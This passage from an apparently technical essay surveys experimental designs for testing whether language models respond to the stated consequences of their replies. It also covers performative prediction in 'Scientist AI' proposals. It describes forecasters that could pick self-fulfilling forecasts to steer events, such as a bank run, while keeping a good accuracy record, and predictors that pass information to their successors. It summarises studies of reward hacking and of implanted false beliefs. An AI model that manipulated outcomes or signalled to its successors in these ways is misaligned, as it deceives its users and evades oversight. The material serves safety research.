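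The chicks that had to walk further reached the cup in 94% of trials when everything they could see moved with it, and in 99% when the cup moved alone. For the chicks that had to walk away from it, the figures were 22% and 35%. These chicks chased the cup down the alley day after day, except for one that sidestepped with its head up, looking at a piece of shiny tape above the cup, and reached the food in 54 of its last 60 trials.

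Most of these chicks failed the causal test, because they didn't adapt to a change in what their steps did. They were clearly still interested in food, and when Hershberger switched the apparatus off, they reached the cup in at least 97% of trials. He proposed that a chick selects what it wants to see, a food cup getting closer, and that its legs follow automatically through a feedback loop, which the apparatus had reversed. Another explanation is that animals approach signs of food by reflex, whether or not this gets them the food. In a similar arrangement for birds such as pigeons, described in *Animal emotion*, a lit key signals food but pecking the key works against getting the food, and pigeons often peck it anyway.

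Tests on people have also had problems. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to turn people's goal-directed responses into habits through long practice. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with a test in which responding prevented the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that the devaluation itself may fail. If it does, a person who still wants the outcome will keep responding, and the experimenter will mistake goal-directed behavior for a habit.

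### Swapping the outcomes

Suppose a program will read a language model's one-letter reply, and the prompt contains two rules: "If the reply is A, the program drains the pond and the fish die. If the reply is B, the program does nothing." The experimenter then writes a second version that swaps the two letters and changes nothing else. If the mention of a program, a pond and dead fish suggests a thriller or a safety test, it does so about equally in both versions. Subtracting one version's result from the other's also cancels out any fixed preference for the letter A.

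The swap doesn't remove the depicted author's own reasons. In the earlier example, where 40% of the possible authors cared about the harm, a pure predictor gave A a probability of 0.32 when A was the harmful answer. When B is harmful instead, the caring authors choose A 95% of the time and the others still choose at random, so the predictor gives

P(A | B kills the fish) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68

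The swap has an effect of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, although the predictor has no preference about fish.

The topic can still change the size of the effect, and even its direction, by changing the mix of likely authors. If some authors want the harm and choose it 95% of the time, the predictor's swap effect is

0.9 × (share who avoid the harm − share who want it)

In the crime story, where 10% avoided the harm and 30% wanted it, the effect is −0.18. An experimenter who took this effect for the model's own preference would conclude that the model preferred the fish to die.

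The coin experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a swap of this kind. A swap can also reveal fixed habits of movement. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids drawn in text. When they swapped the starting square and the goal, which keeps the shortest route the same length, the model did about as well as before, so a habit such as always heading for one corner can't explain its success. But the researchers had given it the task of reaching the goal, so its success is little evidence of any preference beyond the task.

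### Cutting the link

To cut the link, the experimenter keeps the rules in the prompt and makes them idle. The sentence "The program is on tonight" becomes "The program is off tonight", and the fish live whatever the reply is. This is contingency degradation in written form. Together with the swap, it gives four prompts and an estimator:

effect = [ P(A | B kills, on) − P(A | A kills, on) ] − [ P(A | B kills, off) − P(A | A kills, off) ]

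In the second bracket, "kills" refers only to what the idle rules say. For the pure predictor the values are

| Program | Rules say A kills the fish | Rules say B kills the fish | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

and the estimate is 0.36 − 0 = 0.36.

The subtraction is meant to remove responses unrelated to the outcome. For example, a model might also tend to avoid the letter closest to the word "die", adding 0.10 to the effect of the swap. The effect would then be 0.46 with the program on and 0.10 with it off, so the estimate would still be 0.36. But this works only if the habit is equally strong in both conditions. The word "off" might weaken the influence of the whole passage, which would leave some of the habit's effect in the estimate.

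A pure predictor passes both controls because the people it predicts also care whether the program is on. The mildly averse agent from the earlier example produces the same table. The two controls can count against word association, but they don't change the odds between predictor and agent. Even the disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose should give 0.36 if asked what those people would choose, since they want it to forecast agents' behaviour honestly.

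Shkolnikov's insider-trading experiment is the closest published match to this design with a stated consequence, because in one condition the manager already knew about the tip. Arghal and colleagues made a key useless in their grids by removing the door it opened. When the door was on the way to the goal, the model picked up the key every time. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The large drop is a response to the key's usefulness, but the remaining 17% probably has more to do with what keys usually mean in a maze.

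An experimenter could also borrow outcome devaluation by leaving the program on but telling the model that the fish are plastic. This would help show whether the model is responding to the death of the fish or only to the draining of the pond. No published study appears to have run such a test on a language model. A model that predicts human responses well would also pass, because few people would be concerned about plastic fish.

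### An author who cannot know

The author's reasons don't matter if the author can't know about the consequence. Suppose the prompt begins with an operator's note saying that a program will read the next letter and may drain a pond. Below the note is an old school quiz that a pupil filled in by hand in 1962, and the text stops just before the pupil's answer to the last question. The pupil can't have known about the program. If the question gives no reason to prefer A or B, even pupils who love fish will choose A half the time. This holds whichever letter drains the pond, so a pure predictor's expected swap effect is 0. An agent that disliked the outcome itself, and took the note seriously, could still change its probability of choosing A from 0.32 to 0.68. Of the six designs, only this one by itself makes the two hypotheses predict different results in the example. No published experiment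 appears to have tried it.

A real model may fail to keep the pupil's knowledge separate from its own. If it treats the pupil as informed a quarter of the time, the swap effect will be 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09 with no preference involved. The experimenter can estimate how often this happens by asking, in separate runs, whether the pupil could have known about the pond. Adding a version of the prompt in which the pupil has read the operator's note would show how large the effect is when the pupil does know.

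The whole document also has an author, who put a note about a pond above an old quiz. Details like that usually matter later in a story, so a model that predicts what a storyteller would write might have the pupil save the fish by luck. Marks and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their coin results.

Chatbots raise another difficulty, because the Assistant reads the operator's note even if the pupil doesn't. The Assistant might agree to continue the quiz and still pick the letter that spares the fish. A positive result would then show that the preference didn't come from the pupil, but not whether it came from the Assistant or the underlying model. A pretrained model is easier to test in this respect because it is less likely to answer as the Assistant.

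### Random codes

Words such as "yes" and "fall" have associations that can happen to match an outcome. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the manager's knowledge had a much larger effect when "Yes" meant admitting the tip than when "No" did. Codes such as "KOV" and "TIB" have far fewer associations. If the experimenter assigns their meanings at random for each prompt, any remaining bias toward one code will be unrelated to the outcome on average.

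The order of the options should be random as well. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that most models preferred the first available goal, which people did not. Suppose a model picks whatever comes first 70% of the time. If the harmless code always comes first, the model will avoid the harm 70% of the time and appear to care about it. With a random order, the figure becomes

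0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

Random codes don't rule out the possibility that the model is predicting an author who has read what the codes mean. Such an author will look up the code that spares the fish, and a model predicting that author will choose the same code, producing the same effect of 0.36. The codes also make the task harder, because the model has to find the right line in a list before it can act on it. Heads and tails were nearly arbitrary codes in the coin experiment, but a consequence test with newly drawn codes appears to be another untested proposal. It would combine well with the 1962 quiz, because a pupil could not guess the effect of ticking "KOV" from the code itself.

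### Teaching the consequence through documents

An experimenter can keep the test prompts identical by training the consequence into the model's weights. One copy of the model is trained on documents in which KOV drains the pond, and another on documents in which TIB does. The experimenter then asks both copies to choose a code, using a prompt that doesn't mention the pond. Any difference in their choices must come from the training, because identical prompts can't differ in the author they suggest or contain different words that trigger different reactions.

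Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found in *Taken out of context* that models could sometimes act on facts they had seen only in training documents. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked it to reply as each chatbot. GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time after training on 300 identical copies of each description, compared with 2% without this training. Using 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the rate to 17%.

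One of their experiments shows how such a result could be mistaken for a response to incentives. Two copies of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, trained on nearly the same documents, but only one copy's documents described Pangolin. Both copies then went through reward training with a prompt that named Pangolin and asked for a film review. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point and a reply in German earned 10. The copy trained on the Pangolin descriptions soon answered in German 88% of the time, while the other never discovered the bonus. The descriptions covered only what Pangolin does and didn't mention a bonus, so they presumably led the first copy to try German often enough for the rewards to reinforce it.

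Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe a fuller method called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes a detailed account of a world in which the chosen fact is true, then writes news articles, textbook pages and other documents set in that world. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without precautions such as mixing in web pages, the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

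Models usually kept to facts implanted in this way when another model argued against them, but often abandoned facts that had only been stated in a prompt. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used the law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A rule about an invented code and a pond should be easier to teach, since it contradicts nothing the model has already learned.

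The documents can change more than a model's beliefs about consequences. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents in which Claude often reward hacks, meaning it gets a high score by defeating the purpose of a task, and another in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour, and both used the relevant keywords about equally often. In one large model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. If the pond documents included people who avoid KOV for the sake of the fish, a predictor could avoid it just by imitating them. The documents should therefore report what each code does and leave out what anyone chose.

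That precaution may not be enough. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents about a character can link two of the character's behaviours, so that later training on one brings out the other. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that documents affect later behaviour predictably when they introduce a new association, but unpredictably when they are meant to override an old one. Their documents presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models described it favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when they later learned to reward hack. This is another reason to prefer invented codes to familiar acts such as lying.

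Even with perfect documents, the author's reasons would remain. The character who answers the test prompt presumably lives in the world the documents describe and may know what KOV does. A predictor that assumes the character knows this will show the same 0.36 difference between the two copies. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which a model learned fictional facts about its own training from documents, then reasoned about them in deciding how to behave. That experiment used the method in a way that was close to a consequence test, but it seems no one has yet taught two copies opposite consequences for the same pair of answers.

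Preparing a new copy of the model for every fact also takes a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact placed inside a special tag. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 0.09 to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. This makes it easy to try many consequences, but the tag puts the consequence back into the prompt, so the test prompts are no longer identical.

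### Feedback and reversal

The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' definition learned about the ice and the cheese by trying. A language model can do something similar if a program carries out the result of each reply and reports it. The model writes a code, reads that the pond has drained or stayed full, and writes another. After fifty rounds, the experimenter reverses the link between code and outcome without announcing it. No sentence states the rule, so the model can't be reacting to a description of it. Mice have passed a similar reversal test. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, pressing one of two levers stimulated neurons in the mouse's brain. After the experimenters swapped the levers, the three mice they tested changed their preference.

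Two published evaluations have given language models reversal tasks, both with points or rewards as the outcome. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) used a game with two arms, left and right, in which one arm was more rewarding until the other became the better choice. Models were prompted to maximise the total reward, so a model that switched arms may only have been following instructions. In another task, the rewarded arm changed in a regular two-step pattern, and no model recognised the pattern over 20 blocks of trials.

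*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose between two options, the first paying off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these rates were swapped after 50 trials. Centaur shifted away from the first option only weakly, and some runs showed no reversal. Even a clear reversal would have been weak evidence of agency, because Centaur's training data included a similar task, and a model that predicts how participants behave should predict that they switch.

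The weak reversal doesn't count for much either. Imagine a learner that wants the reward but assumes that one option is better throughout. Every payoff from the first option makes it four times as likely, relative to the alternative, that this option is the better one, and every failure makes it four times less likely. If the learner keeps choosing the first option, its expected lead after 50 trials is

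50 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 30 factors of four

After the reversal, the learner loses this lead at the same average rate, so it would need about 50 more trials to switch. Like Hershberger's chicks, it could want the reward throughout and still fail. Telling the learner that reversals may occur would help it, but would also bring back some of the text the design was meant to avoid.

A yoked control could give a second copy of the model the first copy's results, whatever codes the second copy writes. Both logs would report the same drained and full ponds in the same order, but only the first copy would influence them. If only the first copy came to prefer one code, the reports alone could not explain that preference. This control is also a proposal, as is a reversal test in which the prompt states no goal. A model that predicts how human participants would behave could pass both tests, since people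 also respond to whether their choices make a difference.

### Why the evidence never becomes equal

A frozen model can respond to a change in consequences only if the change leaves some trace in its input or its weights. A predictor can use any trace in the input as evidence about the author, and a trace in the weights may have changed its representation of who the authors are. So no design can give the model information about the consequence and guarantee that its other inferences stay the same.

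In the pond example, the trace is only the position of two letters, but even that may matter. Suppose that prompts in which B kills the fish come slightly more often from careful people, so that half of the likely authors care instead of 40%. The predictor then gives

P(A | B kills the fish) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725

and the swap effect grows from 0.36 to about 0.41. More natural scenarios leave larger traces. A story in which telling the truth ruins a company is a familiar one, and a story in which lying ruins it has a different moral and probably a different sort of author.

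To see how much the effect depends on such details, the experimenter can write the rules in many ways, apply the swap to each, and report the spread of the effects as well as their average. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 across wordings, the average over 25 independent wordings will have a standard error of about 0.2/√25 = 0.04. An effect that appears with only one or two wordings probably comes from the wording. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the paraphrases share.

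Repeated samples deal with a different source of error, the randomness of the replies. With n independent replies to each of the four prompts in the estimator, the typical error from sampling is at most

√(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1/√n

With a hundred replies to each prompt, the error is about 0.10, small enough to detect an effect of 0.36. Detecting the leak of 0.09 in the quiz would take about a thousand replies to each prompt. If the model answers immediately, the experimenter can read its probabilities directly instead of sampling. Arghal and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the model reasons first, because the probability of the chosen action is close to one by the time the reasoning ends, so they counted actions over repeated runs.

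A small effect may also mean that the model misunderstood the rules. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) distinguishes whether a model has the abilities a task requires from whether it uses them towards the goal. The experimenter can make the same distinction for consequences with a comprehension check, asking the model which reply drains the pond and whether the program is on. If a model misread the rules in 40% of prompts and chose at random there, a true effect of 0.50 would be measured as 0.30. If it overlooked the word "off", the swap would have the same effect in both conditions and the estimate would be zero. The experimenter should ask these questions in separate conversations, because asking them just before the choice would emphasise the link between reply and consequence.

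A model that answers correctly can report the rule but may not treat the pond as real. Adams and Dickinson could check their rats' aversions by offering the food again. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to look for the belief in tasks that never ask about it. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model believed a false fact about baking temperatures by asking it for smart-oven software and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Such checks are least reliable for facts about the model's own situation, which is where a consequence test most needs them. Sutradhar and Roger decline to say that their models believe such facts, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes them or is going along with what it was told.

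## Predictions that influence what they predict

When the investment fund trades on a forecast, the forecast changes the price it predicts, and even a forecaster with no stake in the price should account for that. Researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. Sometimes each of several forecasts would come true if announced. Accuracy then doesn't determine which one to announce, and the forecaster could choose the one whose outcome it prefers without making an error.

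### Forecasts that come true once announced

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which worried customers all withdraw their money at once. Let q be the published probability, and f(q) the probability of a run once readers have seen it. The forecast is self-consistent if

q = f(q)

Mathematicians call such a q a fixed point of f. Suppose that customers stay calm unless the newspaper puts the risk above one half:

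f(q) = 0.1 if q ≤ 0.5, and f(q) = 0.9 if q > 0.5

Publishing a prediction of 0.4 would make the true probability 0.1, and publishing 0.6 would make it 0.9, so both predictions would be wrong. A prediction of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be correct once published.

The usual ways of scoring forecasts can't separate them. The logarithmic score, which is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, has the same expected value for both:

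0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.33

Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09. An AI that wanted the bank to fail could therefore publish 0.9, and its forecasting record would look as good as that of an AI that wanted the bank to survive. Twenty unconnected banks of this kind would allow 2²⁰, or about a million, equally accurate sets of forecasts.

Some events have no self-consistent forecast. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a collision alarm, which is supposed to prevent the crash it predicts. Let f(q) be the probability of a crash when the alarm reports a risk of q. If the driver brakes only when the reported risk is above 0.5, f(q) might be 0.9 for q up to 0.5 and 0.1 above it, so no q satisfies f(q) = q. This can happen only because f jumps, since a continuous f always has a fixed point.

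The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence events and still match them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient method for finding such forecasts. The method works even if f has jumps, because the forecaster may randomise. For example, the collision alarm could randomly output 0.50 or 0.51. Crashes would then happen half the time, so the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated when rounded to one decimal place.

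Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose an event always has exactly the probability announced, so that f(q) = q. Always announcing 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error of 0.25 is the largest that any fixed announcement can have. Announcing 0 or 1 is also calibrated and is never wrong. A forecaster that aimed only to minimize its error would therefore have to make the event either certain or impossible, and both choices would be equally accurate.

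### When influence improves the score

*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes stable forecasts from optimal ones. A stable forecast scores at least as well as any other on the outcomes that the stable forecast produces. An optimal forecast has the best score when each forecast is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. When the forecast is a single announced probability, the stable forecasts are the fixed points, where the event's probability after the announcement equals the announced one.

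The two standards can disagree even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose that

f(q) = 0.6 + 0.4 × (q − 0.6)

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Announcing 0.8 would raise the event's true probability to 0.68, and the expected squared error would be

0.68 × 0.2² + 0.32 × 0.8² = 0.232

A forecaster that maximized only its score would announce 0.8, even though it predicted that the true probability would then be 0.68. Its score improves because the announcement makes the event more predictable. LawZero gives the cruder example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

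*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, a best-scoring forecast strictly between certainty and impossibility is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about. With two outcomes, some scores bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, but with three or more, no score can guarantee this. Even these two-outcome scores favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so they still give the forecaster an incentive to bring about one outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that scores which normally reward honesty can reward manipulation, and proposes a class of scores that avoids this in a model with two outcomes.

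Whether training creates this incentive depends on how it computes its corrections. The usual correction takes the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. Repeated many times, this moves q towards f(q). Oesterheld and colleagues have a smoother version of the bank run:

f(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The function f has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the forecast starts at 0.5, f(q) is about 0.48, so the forecast drifts down to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, f(q) is about 0.72, so it drifts up to 0.9. The starting point therefore determines whether the bank is likely to fail, although the training does not select for either result. A procedure that tries various forecasts and keeps whichever scores best would instead favour forecasts that make their outcomes easier to predict.

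Krueger and colleagues showed how easily a developer can switch from one kind of training to the other. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist. In their test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has zero variance on the next step. Doing this adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the second number and removes the variance of the first, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

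The learners didn't pick up the trick under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Some learners now used the trick heavily, although the loss function hadn't changed. In a simulated news service, population-based training also made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment prevented the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

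The loss function alone is therefore not enough to tell whether training rewards influence. A developer adds a similar selection step by training ten forecasting models in the ordinary way, deploying them all and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often.

### Conditioning on a forecast and intervening on it

One way to remove the incentive is to have the AI ignore its influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a subsystem occasionally erases an answer before the users see it, and the oracle is designed to always give the answer that would be the best prediction in those cases.

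This is a good design for warnings. A collision alarm should report the risk that the driver would face without it, even though the forecast becomes wrong once the driver brakes. The design suits the investment fund less well. If the price has a 30% chance of falling when nobody reads the forecast and a 70% chance when the fund trades on it, the oracle will answer 0.3 and the fund will lose money by relying on it.

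Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to take its influence into account without gaining an incentive to use it. To do this, it has to work out what would happen if the system announced q. Past records can give the wrong answer to that question. Suppose bad news arrives on half of all days, and without a forecast the price falls with probability 0.8 after bad news and 0.2 after good news. Publishing the forecast "fall" adds 0.1 to either figure. If a forecaster has only ever published "fall" after bad news, then

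P(price falls | "fall" published) = 0.9

P(price falls | do("fall" published)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The first line conditions on the forecast, so the forecast counts as evidence of bad news. The second line intervenes on the forecast, as if somebody had published "fall" on a randomly chosen day.

Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat every released forecast as an intervention, which can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. For a question y in context x, with Q as the predictor's probability, a self-consistent forecast satisfies

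q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

In the first bank-run example, the predictor would answer 0.1 to "what if the newspaper published 0.4?" and 0.9 to "what if it published 0.6?". Each question has one correct answer, which addresses a critic's worry that no unique correct probability exists when the probability affects the outcome. The predictor supplies the whole function f, and ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, finds the fixed points and chooses which one to release. If there are none, it can release a forecast that is nearly a fixed point.

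The scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. It may, for example, prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, which for the bank would be 0.1. The scaffold also compares the risk from releasing a forecast with the risk from withholding it. If a run has probability 0.1 when the newspaper publishes nothing, releasing 0.9 would raise the log-odds of a run by

ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 4.4

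and a scaffold with a lower limit than that would withhold the forecast. The whole system therefore adapts to the consequences of its outputs, and whether it counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. The preference for a solvent bank is in software that people can read, rather than hidden in the predictor's weights.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, suggest that one could choose among consistent forecasts without considering consequences, for instance by selecting the one that "commits the least about the future". That rule can't separate 0.1 from 0.9, because they are equally far from one half. The developers would need another criterion or a coin toss, and either would affect whether the bank survives.

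During training, no reward or correction may depend on what happens after the system releases a forecast. Developers also can't choose between versions of the predictor based on their later results, which rules out the kind of selection that caused problems in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If people later record what a forecast caused, developers can add that record to the data for a new training run as an ordinary observation, but the current run uses only its fixed data.

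### Relabelling equally probable futures

Bengio and colleagues also express the lack of preference as a symmetry. They consider every complete way the world could go, and define a relabelling σ that sends each possible world to another with the same past. The relabelling must also preserve the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, so that every event is exactly as probable as the event it becomes. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

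Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such relabelling and every question it can answer.

For example, if a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two villages gets a grant, σ could exchange heads and tails along with everything that follows from them. An invariant predictor must then treat the villages alike. Rain and dry weather usually can't be exchanged because they aren't equally probable, so the predictor can still assign rain a low probability. σ can also exchange self-consistent forecasts that have equal prior probability. If 0.1 and 0.9 are such a pair for the bank, an invariant predictor can't favour one of them because of its consequences.

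The Bayesian posterior, which is the predictor's training target, always has this symmetry. If D is the training data, then

P(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P(y | x, D)

The middle step works because σ doesn't change the data or the prior P₀. But a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy.

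Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a random walk. A counter starts at zero and moves one step right or left at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the forecast the system releases for that step, limited to between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the counter without ever making an incorrect forecast.

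Now take the mirror image of the future. Every right step becomes a left step, every position z becomes −z, and every released forecast q becomes 1 − q. If the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally probable, this relabelling preserves it. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − 0.5 be the predictor's bias towards the right at position z. The equation becomes

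b(−z) = −b(z), and therefore b(0) = 0

Mathematicians call such a function odd. To steer the counter to +3 from anywhere, a predictor would have to push right at every position below 3, including zero and all negative positions. The table compares that policy with an invariant predictor that gives the same forecasts to the right of zero.

| Position | Q(right) when steering to +3 | Q(right) for the invariant predictor |
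|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The invariant predictor pulls towards +3 to the right of zero and towards −3 to the left. From zero, it is equally likely to go either way, so +3 can't be its only target.

The mirror doesn't exclude a target at zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A predictor that gives 0.25 at every positive position and 0.75 at every negative one has a bias that is an odd function of position, and it would keep the counter within one step of zero about 78% of the time. An unbiased walk is typically about ten steps from zero after a hundred steps. The table shows a similar gap, because a predictor with a target three steps from zero, on either side, would also pass.

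Other relabellings can rule out more. In a second version of the example, the positions form a ring and a random offset shifts the counter after deployment. No position is special, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them. Even in the original walk, flipping a single step and the forecasts for it, while leaving all earlier steps alone, also seems to preserve the prior. A predictor with this symmetry would have to give 0.5 everywhere. But both this argument and the mirror argument assume a uniform prior over released forecasts, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a modelling choice.

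Real events rarely have such symmetries. A relabelling that swapped a rise in the share price for a fall would also have to change wages, dividends, newspaper reports and everything else connected with the price, without making any of it more or less probable. Showing a violation of invariance requires finding a relabelling that moves the relevant events, so Bengio and colleagues call invariance a specification rather than a practical black-box test. They don't analyse how many useful relabellings exist outside their examples.

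An invariant predictor can still take consequences into account. In the pond experiment, it can expect people to avoid the letter that kills the fish, because live and dead fish have different effects on what people do. Random codes such as "KOV" and "TIB" come closer to a true relabelling, since the prior should favour neither code by much.

### Even-handed training and lopsided models

Fornasiere and colleagues describe invariance as a property of both the trained predictor and each update to it, while Bengio and colleagues require it only of the training. A new network will almost certainly violate the symmetry because its weights start out random. A partly trained one may make larger errors on one side than the other.

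Training is invariant if it treats mirror-image predictors alike:

probability(σQ → σQ′) = probability(Q → Q′)

Q is the predictor before an update, and Q′ is the predictor after it. If one random start in the counter example leads to a predictor that leans right, the mirror-image start is equally likely to lead to one that leans left. If both starts are equally probable, the training favours neither direction, but any single run can still produce a predictor that leans left or right.

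Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further argument that a trained predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. They compare predictors with about the same loss, and prove that at every stage of training

P(predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share. The proof is short, assuming such a C exists. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer informal arguments for it. Because the training signal doesn't depend on the consequences of predictions, they expect any increase in the share of dangerous predictors to come only from accidental correlations.

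They illustrate a small R with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors would probably be far from independent. A predictor that had learned to treat flattery as harmless might make most of these mistakes for that one reason, and the share of such predictors could be closer to one in a hundred than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their appendix, noting that the rarity argument weakens if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

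Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective can't be invariant if it rewards a predictor for causing preferred outcomes. They leave to future work the exact relationship between the symmetry requirement and the simpler rule against rewarding consequences.

### The cost in accuracy

Critics of Scientist AI have objected that a predictor which answers as though its words had no effect will be less accurate, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. This is a sound objection to using a counterfactual oracle for the fund's forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues agree in general that ignoring performative prediction risks systematic error. But the 2026 design does account for the predictor's influence, because the predictor is asked what would happen after each possible forecast. Only the training signal excludes what the released forecasts actually cause.

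The objection still has some force, because the predictor has to estimate f without learning from the effects of its current forecasts. In the example with good and bad news, the records contained no day on which the forecaster published "fall" after good news, so the correct answer for such a day, 0.3, has to come from a causal model. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training on questions about interventions, and deliberately creating small cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the data.

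Another critic doubts that a system can learn the correct causal model without taking actions or making causal assumptions. That seems too pessimistic, since a predictor can learn from other people's experiments and use assumptions such as causes coming before their effects. The doubt is more serious for the effects of the predictor's own forecasts. Readers may trust a new and unusually accurate AI far more than they trusted any earlier forecaster, so their past reactions could be a poor guide. If customers panic at a published risk of 0.05 but the predictor believes they will stay calm until it passes 0.5, the scaffold will release 0.1 as a safe and self-consistent forecast and cause the bank run.

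Recording the run and training a new predictor on it would correct the mistake, but it would also let one predictor's forecasts affect the next one's training data. A critic has suggested that a predictor could use its forecasts to pass information to its successors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the current training run doesn't reward attempts to influence later data. This removes the incentive within one run, but over several generations the developers would also have to avoid keeping a design because its forecasts had come true, since a forecast can come true by influencing the outcome.

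## What experiments with stated stakes have found

Researchers have offered language models money, threatened them with punishment and pain, and changed the prizes in games. Most of them were studying something else, such as how well a model can stand in for a human subject. The results still bear on consequence sensitivity, as long as we account for everything else that changed along with the stated outcome.

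### Encouragement, bonuses and threats

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures how fully a model uses its abilities on an assigned task. In the simplest task, the model stacks two blocks and tries to make the tower as tall as possible. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine measurements by about 0.3 cm. The score is

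goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

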